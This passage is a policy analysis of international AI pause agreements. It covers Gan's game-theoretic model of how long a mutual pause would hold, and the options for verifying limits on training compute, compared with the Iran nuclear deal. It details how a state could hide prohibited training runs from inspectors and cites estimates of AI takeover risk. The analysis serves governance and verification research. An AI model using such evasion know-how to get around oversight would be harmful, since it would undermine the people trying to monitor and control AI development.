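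In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates both for a hypothetical pause between two leading AI powers. He asks how long the two rivals would voluntarily keep the pause going. His scenario starts when AI can automate coding and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes the leader 18 months at full speed. The numbers describe this scenario and are not estimates of what either country can do.

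### Why a six-month lead buys a year

The follower advances by doing its own research and by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. It might use algorithms the leader discovered, or train its models on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation). The follower has more to learn when it is further behind, so Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the gap each month.

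When the leader halts, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy. If its own research covers *a* units of progress a month and the gap at the halt is *G*₀, the catch-up time is

*T*\* = ln(1 + *u*) / δ, where *u* = δ*G*₀ / *a*

Here *u* compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower's own research covers 1 unit a month and diffusion adds 3.9, it keeps pace with a leader moving at 4.9. A six-month lead is then about 29 units, and δ is about 13 percent. After the halt, the follower slows as the gap closes, to about 3 units a month at halfway and 1 near the end. The formula gives a catch-up time of about 12 months, compared with six at the follower's original speed.

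Gan borrowed the 12-month assumption from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at roughly four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan calculates that for both figures to be true, 58 percent of China's progress must come from diffusion if the lead is eight months, and 94 percent if it is four. In his full model, in which research speeds up as compute grows and models improve, a six-month lead implies 81 percent.

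A spy who copied the weights of the leader's best model could close most of the gap at once. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies are far from secure against foreign governments.

### What one country can do alone

In Gan's scenario, the leader can halt for up to 12 months without an agreement and still be ahead when it restarts. If it spends that time on safety research, the chance of a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI falls from 80 percent in an open race to 29 percent. A 12-month pause by both countries lowers it only slightly further, to 27 percent. But a mutual pause can last longer, and the chance falls to 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36.

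These figures assume that the country that finishes first also ends the danger from its rival's AI, perhaps through a defensive intervention. If the follower's programme instead runs to completion, the chance of catastrophe is 99 percent in an open race, 94 percent after the one-sided pause and 79 percent after a two-year mutual pause. The high starting risk comes from an example in which the AI Futures Project assumed a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover if development continues at full speed.

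A leader could also slow down without stopping. To stay ahead, it would need to spend only about 0.85 percent of its compute on making models more capable, but the follower would then end up almost level, leaving the leader no time to respond to cheating.

Some domestic safety rules make the world less safe in this model. Gan tests a ceiling on the risk a developer may run each month, and a rule that researchers may only use AI models several months old to help build new ones. Without a follower, the ceiling would cut the leader's risk from 75 to 65 percent, and the rule on older models would cut it to 68 percent. With the follower racing, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, and the rule on older models raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when models are most capable, so the follower catches up and two countries are running very dangerous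 systems at once.

A fixed division of compute does better because it spreads the delay over the whole period. With 5 percent for capability research, 25 percent for safety and the rest for customers, the global risk is 41 percent. This counts against the AI Futures Project's view that risk ceilings are the best form of domestic regulation because they slow development late. The project concedes that slowing earlier might be better if rivals can easily steal or distil a leader's models.

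Washington could also try to lengthen the catch-up time. Halving diffusion from the leader to the follower, for example through better security at AI companies, adds 2.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might, adds 1.3 months. Gan does not estimate the cost or feasibility of either. But if most of a follower's progress comes from the leader, protecting the leader's secrets could add more time than restricting the follower's chips.

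### What it takes to deter a breakout

A mutual pause can last longer than a one-sided one, but each country has a reason to cheat. Gan models this as a game in which each government chooses to pause or advance. He assigns survival a value of 1 and strategic control a value of 4, and assumes the countries share control equally if both pause or both advance.

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Worth to the country |
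|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 10% | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and nobody answers | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 20% | 0.6 |

If both countries comply, for example, each has a 90 percent chance of surviving with half of the control, an outcome worth 3, so the expected value is 2.7. The pause itself reduces each country's payoff by 0.2. Development reduces the payoff of a country that advances by 0.8.

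Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0. Suppose instead that inspectors uncover a secret advance at an average rate of *m* findings a month. If they find it within the response window, *w*, the complying country restarts and the cheat gets only 1.0. The chance that they find nothing in time is *e*^(−*mw*). Cheating is then no better than complying if

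*e*^(−*mw*) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

or, equivalently, if *mw* is at least ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. Gan calls this number the breakout temptation.

With a 12-month window, 0.0319 findings a month would be enough to deter cheating. At that rate, inspectors would take about 31 months on average to find a breakout and would have a 32 percent chance of finding it in time. That chance would suffice because a successful cheat gains only 0.7 over complying, while one who gets caught loses 1.5.

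The countries must also be willing to accept the monitoring. Gan assumes that it reduces each country's payoff by 27 times *m*. The agreement is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. Dividing the temptation by this maximum gives the critical window, 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. If the response window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout reduces each country's payoff by more than the agreement adds.

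### Why the window shrinks during a pause

The pause stops training but not the construction of data centres. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months. Each fourfold increase in compute doubles the speed of research, so after two years the follower could do research four times as fast. It would still be as far behind, but if it broke out of the pause, it would catch up with the halted leader much sooner.

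| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Worth of complying, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window for answering cheating falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but each country would prefer a race, with its payoff of 1.0, to paying for inspectors.

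A pause could hide the kind of large, rapid shift in power that leads to war in Powell's model. A government that looked only at its rival's AI models would see no change for two years, while the time it had to respond fell by half.

The date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and the speed of the response:

| Change to the main example | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|
| No change | Month 18.9 |
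| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Restarting takes one month | Month 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months | Month 19.1 |

The pause in the example is scheduled to last 36 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement still works at month 31.8, when the remaining 4.2 months are too short for a breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart.

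None of these dates comes near the five-year pause in Plan A. The comparison is not exact, since Plan A would freeze AI at the level of top human experts, whereas Gan's main example freezes it when it has only just automated coding. But the AI Futures Project also recognises that compute that builds up unused during an agreement, which it calls "dry tinder", could lead to a very fast takeoff if the agreement dissolved.

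### When the rivals are closer together

The follower in the main example is very weak, since its own research is only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow and it relies on copying for the rest of its progress. A more independent rival leaves less time. If diffusion supplied 41 percent of the follower's initial progress instead of 81 percent, with the same six-month lag, the catch-up time would start at 7.6 months and the agreement would last only until month 2.5. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin.

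If the two countries start level, whichever cheats is ahead from the day it starts, so how long an agreement can last depends on how large a lead the cheat needs. Gan finds that the countries could keep an agreement until month 12.4 if a breakout had to gain the equivalent of a year's progress at full speed to be decisive. If six months' progress were enough, no agreement would be possible.

The leader may cheat too. In the main example, Gan assumes the other side always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If this window also shrinks as compute grows, and a year's progress is decisive, it becomes the shorter of the two response windows and the agreement again ends at month 12.4.

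The countries may also expect unequal shares of control from a race. If the leader would get 55 percent, the follower gains less from the agreement, so it is more tempted to cheat and will pay for less monitoring. The agreement then ends at month 10.8, or at month 2.9 if the leader would get 60 percent.

These results support making a deal while one country is well ahead in compute, since the leader would have more time to catch cheating. They also suggest that the deal will get harder to maintain if the follower builds up its own research. China's dependence on American discoveries is therefore one of the most important and least certain numbers in the model.

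### Safety research and the threat to restart

An agreement could also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk left after a 36-month mutual pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. He applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the game, which raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6. The critical window falls to 5.44 months, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

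Inspectors would have to check that the research was really about safety. The AI Futures Project thinks regulators would find it very difficult to separate safety research from work that makes models more capable. It suggests making companies publish nearly all their safety work, so that a company that disguised capability research as safety work would be giving it to competitors.

A more dangerous race can weaken the agreement. The threat to restart deters cheating only if the complying country would carry it out. With the numbers in the table it would, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. But if the chance of a race ending in catastrophe were above 53 percent, with everything else unchanged, waiting would be the better choice, and the cheating country could advance without fear of a response.

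When Gan puts the 80 percent risk from his simulation into the game, no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout for the first six months. After that, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to join one to be believable, and the agreement works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where takeoff at full speed carries a 25 percent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but the two sides gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost immediately. The agreement therefore depends on both governments thinking a race is dangerous, but not so dangerous that they would rather lose than join one.

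### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan says that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control, but small changes in them matter a great deal. If a successful breakout were worth 4 instead of 3.2, the critical window would be 12.5 months, longer than the window on the first day, and there could be no agreement. The cost of monitoring is just as uncertain. At the start of the pause, each country spends on inspections 57 percent of what it gains from the agreement, which seems like a lot if the alternative is a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. But this covers only resources, and a government may care more about the secrets inspectors could learn.

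Every finding of cheating in Gan's game is true. A false alarm would make a complying country restart needlessly, and the possibility of one would make it slower to act on a real finding. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists ambiguous findings among the wider challenges for verification, along with attribution and increasingly efficient compute. It also notes that a cheat will choose the route where inspectors are least likely to catch it, so a system of checks is roughly as good as its weakest check.

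Deterrence here means only that cheating is not worth the gamble. A country that cheats anyway at the start of the pause has a 68 percent chance of succeeding. Reducing that to 10 percent would take 0.19 findings a month and cost more than three times what the agreement is worth. Even if both countries spent everything they gained from the agreement on monitoring, cheating would still succeed about half the time. Most defence ministries would probably find that risk unacceptable, particularly if they thought the rival's leaders were reckless or had misjudged the odds.

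Catching the leader may also not gain the follower anything. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader pauses for the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader. But the follower then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same level of capability. The leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, at month 39.6. In this example, a breakout is decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack or a military operation.

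The dates are therefore too unreliable to base a treaty on. The argument behind them is stronger because it assumes only that compute keeps growing during the pause and that a cheat could use it for research. If so, a standard for detecting cheating that is good enough in the first month will be too weak by the twenty-fourth.

### Other models of restraint

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition. In their game-theoretic model, winning the race carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how bad states think losing control would be compared with the benefit of winning safely.

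In the model, two equal rivals in a fairly predictable, winner-takes-all contest will both race if losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses even if the other does not. Between those thresholds, each is willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, so verification could help. If one country is far enough ahead, it may pause while the laggard tries to overtake it.

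Roussel and colleagues agree with Gan that restraint is hardest between near equals. But the states in their model choose only once and have no inspectors, so it cannot show how long a pause would last. A state that "pauses" can still win, so pausing is more like slow, careful development than a halt.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a more destructive war requires a larger prize to justify a first strike. In its model of a race to AGI, the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision to deploy, because a country that waits does nothing to stop its rival from causing the disaster and has no second strike to deter it. In Gan's model, by contrast, one country's restraint lowers the risk even if the other races, and the ability to restart takes the place of retaliation. Which model is more accurate depends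 on how much danger a second racer adds and whether a restart could come in time.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models what a country gains by being the first to leave an agreement. If winning the race is worth about 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power, and leaving first gives a country no more than a 75 percent chance of winning, a perceived risk of catastrophe of around 10 percent is enough to keep both countries in the agreement. This encouraging result depends on how much winning is worth. If winning is worth three times as much as the present balance and losing is worth nothing, the perceived risk would have to be about 56 percent.

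The paper also compares two ways of using special chips to enforce an agreement. The chips could either provide proof of what they are doing or block anything forbidden. If they block forbidden uses, a country that secretly found a way around the lock could start training at once, while its rival would first have to work out how to unlock its own chips. With chips that only provide proof, the complying country can respond immediately. In Gan's main example, a two-month delay in unlocking would shorten the agreement by eight months.

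### Breakout time in the Iran nuclear deal

In the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, negotiators sought time to respond to cheating by lengthening Iran's breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon (Washington Institute, *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*). FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) reports that Kerry, then US secretary of state, repeatedly promised to extend it from "about two months" to at least a year. According to the Washington Institute, American officials thought a year would be long enough to detect a violation and respond with diplomacy or force.

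Analysts could calculate Iran's breakout time from quantities that inspectors could check. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* explains that the nuclear deal limited Iran to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent, and to 5,060 working centrifuges of its oldest type. For AI, there is no agreed amount of computing that wins a race, and catch-up time depends on how fast a rival can copy and invent, which inspectors cannot measure by examining its machines.

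Both measures can make a cheater seem closer to winning than it is. After breakout, Iran would still have had to turn its uranium into a working bomb, as the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* notes. Gan's follower would still have to turn its lead into a usable advantage.

The most useful difference is that the Iran deal held enrichment capacity level for more than a decade, while Gan's pause lets computing capacity grow. Breakout time under the Iran deal was therefore not supposed to shrink until the limits began to expire. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that even if Iran complied fully, breakout time would fall to about 10 weeks from year 13 and to less than three weeks by year 16. Gan's pause resembles a deal that forbids Iran to enrich uranium for a bomb but lets it install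 as many new centrifuges as it likes.

This suggests that a pause should limit the growth of compute as well as its use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a cap on all the compute in data centres, which governments could enforce by tracking the chip supply chain. In Gan's equations, the window would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing, though better algorithms could still shorten it. Companies would lose a lot of business under a cap, because the same chips serve customers. But a pause meant to last five years would probably need one.

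The Iran deal also shows why an agreement should not be judged by its response window alone. It broke down for political reasons that calculating breakout time would not have revealed. The United States withdrew in 2018, while the limits that kept breakout time above a year were still in force. Iran then put more centrifuges into operation and enriched uranium beyond the permitted level, the Washington Institute reports.

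### What a crisis would change

Gan measures whether two governments would choose to keep an agreement, not whether either would have reason to act first in a crisis. His agreement could end without any confrontation if both governments decided at month 19 that inspections cost too much, declined to renew and went back to racing. An agreement still worth keeping could be dangerous in a standoff if one side believed the other had already cheated.

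A long response window should still help in a crisis. If a breakout takes eight months to succeed, one that begins on the first day of a two-week standoff cannot affect how the standoff ends, and leaders have time to check the evidence. But the window opens when the cheating starts, which may be long before inspectors find it. If they discover a training run during the standoff that began six months earlier, leaders have two months to respond instead of eight.

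A crisis would also change the numbers in the game. If a government sent half the inspectors home at the start of the pause and the rate of findings fell by half, the chance of catching a breakout in time would drop from 32 to 17 percent. Cheating would then be worth 2.8, compared with 2.5 for complying. Leaders who expected a war might also value strategic control more. If its value rose from 4 to 6, the critical window would lengthen to 8.6 months and the agreement would last only until about month 12. Restarting could take less time if a government on alert had its engineers ready, or more if it had diverted its chips to the armed forces.

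In Gan's game, the complying country can only restart or wait. A real government could also sabotage or attack the rival's data centres, and it would be most tempted to do so if it discovered a breakout too late to close the gap by restarting. A short response window could therefore be more dangerous than the game implies.

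## Detecting a prohibited training run

Gan's model assumes that inspectors find secret training at some average rate but does not specify how. Larger runs are easier to detect because they need more chips, electricity and staff. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes this one of its main arguments for basing verification on compute. Large computing clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and the computing power used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

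### How big a prohibited run would be

If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it contributes about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP to a 90-day training run. We assume each installed chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including power for its share of the servers, networking and cooling.

| Training compute | H100s needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.45 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
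| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 450 MW |

These figures are rough. Newer chips are faster, so the same run would fit in a smaller building. A developer could also use fewer chips for longer.

A lower cap is harder to verify because a run that breaks it can be much smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals that would ban training above caps ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Exceeding the highest cap within 90 days would take as much electricity as several hundred thousand American homes use, while exceeding the lowest, which is the cap in the MIRI draft, would take as much as a few hundred homes use.

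### What a monitor can see from outside

The least intrusive method is to count chips as they leave the factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and could halt production if the tracking failed. Tracking would give early warning, since a developer has to obtain chips before training on them, but it would not show when training began.

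Chips already in use are a bigger problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect more work would identify many of the other owners, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. If each were as fast as an H100, a million chips could complete about 300 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. One hidden owner is unlikely to have them all, but the records would have to be extremely good to rule out a small run. Even if investigators traced 99.9 percent of the world's chips, the remaining 20,000 or so could complete six runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in the same period, though not one of 10²⁶.

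Checking chip producers' sales records is among the methods most ready for use, because producers could hand the records over immediately. But the records show only who first bought a chip, and someone may have moved or resold it since. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports that in November 2026 Trump ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of illegally transferring Nvidia chips to China, the third such action he had authorised that year.

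Satellites can find large data centres without the other side's permission, and researchers already use commercial images to do this. Analysts look for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists as distinguishing features. They can also follow construction over months or years, from land clearing to finished roofs. A new site large enough for a 10²⁶ run would probably attract attention well before anyone trained a model there. Public lists of data centres are often incomplete, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats images as an independent check on them.

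Satellites are much less reliable at detecting data centres that draw less than about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten base that threshold on a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the analysis provides little evidence about whether satellites could detect a 4.5-megawatt site, the size needed for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run.

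Smaller sites are harder to spot mainly because their cooling equipment is less conspicuous. A 10-megawatt site needs large chillers or rows of cooling towers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 100-kilowatt site fits in a 12-metre container.

Intelligence agencies may be better than public researchers at finding sites, but a government may also try to hide one. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a deliberately hidden facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 100,000 could perform about 3 × 10²⁶.

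Thermal images can show, day or night, whether a building is giving off heat. The commercial satellite HotSat-2 takes them at a resolution of 3.5 metres. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that HotSat-2's sensor is poorly suited to measuring sea temperatures, and that the sensors designed for that produce much coarser images. An operator could also switch an existing data centre from inference to training with little change in how it looks from orbit.

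Electricity records could reveal a new site soon after it started up, because data centres draw a high, steady load. But some factories and cryptocurrency mines do too. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of about 75 megawatts, which is more than the 10²⁶ run would need. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Investigators would therefore have far more places to check for a 10²⁴ run than for a 10²⁶ run.

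Utilities already keep records of electricity use, but a government that was cheating could withhold or falsify them, and a site with its own generators might not appear in them. Power readings from inside a data centre would be more useful, though they might not show whether the chips were training a model or running one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be hard to use power readings to distinguish the two if a government was trying to deceive the inspectors.

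### What inspectors can check inside

Governments could declare how many chips they have and where, and let inspectors count them and install cameras to check that nobody moves them. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start at once, and prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because the chip supply chain is narrow and developers are getting better at training across several sites. The first count would be slow, but cameras could then quickly show if a chip was removed.

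Servers in known places could also help verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing its reply. The delay shows the farthest away the chip could be. The method would probably require new chips or an added processor, and someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

An inventory does not cover chips a government has not declared, or show what the declared chips are doing. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could carry out a 10²⁵ FLOP training run with 3.2 percent of its chips, and a 10²⁴ FLOP run with 0.3 percent. To rule out a small violation, inspectors would have to account for nearly all the chips' working time.

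Restricting the links between chips could make large training runs impractical. Thousands of chips normally exchange updates to a model's weights throughout training, while chips that answer users' questions mostly need to send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. If the outside connection carried 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take more than a day.

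Inspectors could check these connections without reading anyone's code, and Scher and Thiergart think operators would need only minor modifications to existing technology. The restriction is weaker against training methods that send smaller updates less often. Public examples of such training are far below frontier scale, so it is hard to know how much the restriction would slow a determined government.

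Inspectors could also record the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture all of this traffic but pass on only short digital fingerprints of it. Inspectors could later ask the operator to reproduce some of the work and check that the fingerprints match. The device would not directly prevent secret training, but it would make the trained model harder to smuggle out. Similar devices on the links between chips could capture evidence of the training itself.

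Records made by the chips could be more detailed. Some chips can already prove which software they loaded, or run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot easily read or alter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says this approach could reveal the most, but warns that states might not trust the companies that supply the chips and might have to replace insecure chips. *Beyond Training* (2026) is more optimistic about the narrower task of proving that a particular model produced a particular answer. It notes that the underlying hardware is already in commercial use, and estimates that companies could comply within two or three years if they were required to use it. Such proofs would help enforce a training limit indirectly, by reducing the chip time that inspectors cannot account for.

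The most intrusive check is to inspect the computation. An operator would declare what its chips had done, and inspectors would rerun a random sample to see if they got the same results. If false entries made up 3.2 percent of the record, as they might in the 10²⁵ example, about 90 checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If they made up only 0.3 percent, as in the 10²⁴ example, inspectors would need about 930 checks for the same chance.

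Small rounding differences can make two runs of the same program give different results, which would give a cheat an excuse for a suspicious result. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that modern inference software produces identical results if the inspector knows certain details of how the operator ran it. This removes an important obstacle to checking inference. But the two sides would still need a computer they both trusted to rerun the program, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

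AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with permission to read code, messages, work logs and records of computing use. They could also question employees, and might notice an unapproved run soon after it began. Companies would have to expose many of their secrets but would not need new technology. The inspectors could still miss a project at a site they did not know about.

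An employee might reveal a site hosting a prohibited training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as separate layers of verification, and says they could give some assurance with relatively little preparation. How well they would work is uncertain, since it depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. A 320-chip project could keep the secret among fewer people than a 32,000-chip project.

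### What the compute count leaves out

Undeclared chips matter most at the start of an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments that reliably track all new chips have to find the hidden ones only once. A mistake in the first count could therefore undermine the agreement for years. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics chips, which could become more useful for prohibited training as hardware and methods improve.

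Developers can also spread a run across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run. Ten sites of 4.5 megawatts would have enough chips for a 10²⁶ run, although each would be too small for satellites to find reliably. The sites would have to exchange data, and each would add staff and suppliers who might reveal the project. But inspectors still could not safely ignore small data centres, even under a fairly high cap.

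If the agreement didn't count compute already spent on existing models, a government could keep improving them through post-training (further training after the main run), which takes relatively little compute. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. Exceeding it within 90 days would take only about 32 H100s, twice the number allowed outside a monitored facility. They would draw about 45 kilowatts, which nobody is likely to notice from outside.

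AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors inside a company could test how much a model had improved and check which skills the training data covered. This could work better than counting FLOP, but the inspectors would have to judge which improvements were dangerous.

Running a model does not count as training, but a model may solve harder problems if it has more computing time, so a country with more chips can get more out of the same model. A government could therefore comply with a strict training limit and still become considerably more capable. In some kinds of post-training, the model also makes many attempts at a task, which can make the chips' activity look like ordinary use.

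Algorithmic progress, which weakens a fixed cap, also makes verification harder. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. If governments lowered the cap to keep up, inspectors would have to look for 4.5-megawatt sites instead of 45-megawatt ones.

The research restrictions in the MIRI draft should slow this progress, but a few researchers with modest computers are harder to find than a data centre. As of late 2026, no technical method could reliably show that nobody in a rival country has had a useful idea.

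### How ready verification is

Studies disagree about how soon governments could verify compliance with a limit on training compute. According to AI Frontiers, governments could begin whenever they found the political will, because inspectors can use the monitoring systems that AI companies already have. Scher and Thiergart concluded in November 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but they were still fairly hopeful because physical access can often make up for missing technology.

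*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent layers of verification that states could eventually build. Three rely on people and three on chips, network devices or sensors. Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, but the three technical layers will probably be possible to evade until research advances substantially. The paper covers activity that uses thousands of chips for several months, which would exclude a 10²⁴ FLOP run on 320 chips.

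*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, is somewhat more optimistic. It finds that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and could verify AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues are more cautious about existing methods, which they say vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The group includes both Chinese and Western researchers, so the paper is evidence that experts on both sides can at least discuss verification in similar terms, though not that their governments would accept any of the methods.

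Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists tools that are still needed, including network taps, power monitors and ways to prove that a computer's memory has been erased. Amodo develops such tools, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but important equipment is missing according to the other studies as well.

Much of the disagreement is about inspectors' access. The United States and China could check a great deal with existing methods if they let each other's inspectors into their AI companies. Otherwise, they would have to wait for devices that could confirm compliance without revealing too much. AI Frontiers is right that the technology is not the only obstacle, but it may underestimate how much governments would dislike letting inspectors in.

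AI Frontiers expects chip records, satellite images and electricity data to make secret projects difficult to hide, but Koopmanschap and Barten think that detecting hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as the cap is lowered. The size example supports AI Frontiers if the cap is 10²⁷ FLOP, but Koopmanschap and Barten if it is 10²⁴ or 10²⁵. Their estimate for the rest of the verification system may be too optimistic, since they do not examine legal and commercial obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

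Scher and colleagues believe the MIRI agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it today. This is more plausible than a claim that inspectors could catch every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, because the agreement combines chip tracking with intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and research restrictions. Its low compute cap might also leave time to find a prohibited project before it became dangerous.

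### Detecting a run in time

Arms-control negotiators do not usually expect to catch every violation. In 1988, when the US Senate was considering a treaty to eliminate intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the American negotiator Paul Nitze set out a widely used standard for effective verification. His standard was that the United States should be able to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit.

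The International Atomic Energy Agency applies a similar idea to nuclear material. Its inspectors aim to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of plutonium (8 kilograms) within one month if it has been separated, and within three months if it is still in spent fuel. The deadline for low-enriched uranium is about a year. These deadlines reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into part of a bomb.

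There is no agreed "significant quantity" of training compute. A run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling but use less compute than the draft's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, so failing to detect it might do little harm. If only runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more would threaten the other side, inspectors would need to find runs at least a hundred times larger than the cap, and would have a much better chance of doing so. A low cap is therefore harder to enforce strictly, but it could leave a useful safety margin, at least until better algorithms reduced it.

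Detection also depends on how often inspectors visit. If they visit each known data centre at random, once every 90 days on average, they would miss a 90-day run 37 percent of the time, even if they always recognised a prohibited run when they saw one. Visiting once a month on average would reduce that to 5 percent. A developer could carry out the 10²⁵ run more slowly, using about 800 chips and 1.1 megawatts for a year, but inspectors visiting every 90 days on average would then miss it less than 2 percent of the time. At a hidden site, the smaller project would be harder to find, though there would be more time for a leak.

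A violator may still get some benefit from a run that is stopped early. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they might keep a useful system or resume later. The best warning would come before training started, from a missing shipment of chips or an unexplained building, though neither would prove that anyone had broken the agreement.

The time leaders have to decide whether the evidence is good enough also depends on the response window, which in Gan's main example falls from 12 months to under six after two years. If inspectors then discovered a 90-day run on the day it finished, and the other country needed two months to restart its own training, leaders would have about three weeks to decide.

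## Telling cheating from accident, sabotage and false alarm

Leaders who have three weeks to respond to an apparent breakout will spend part of that time finding out what happened. They first need to know whether a prohibited training run took place. If it did, they need to know who ran it, whether the state ordered it and whether the state intended a breakout. Those last three questions make up attribution, and each needs different evidence.

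### Four questions after an alarm

Inspectors can use physical evidence, such as chips, power readings and records of computation, to establish whether a run took place. Finding out who ran it is harder if the data centre rents its chips to customers. A prohibited run in Malaysia, for example, might involve a Chinese developer, a Singaporean supplier and American hardware, and all four governments could truthfully deny having ordered it.

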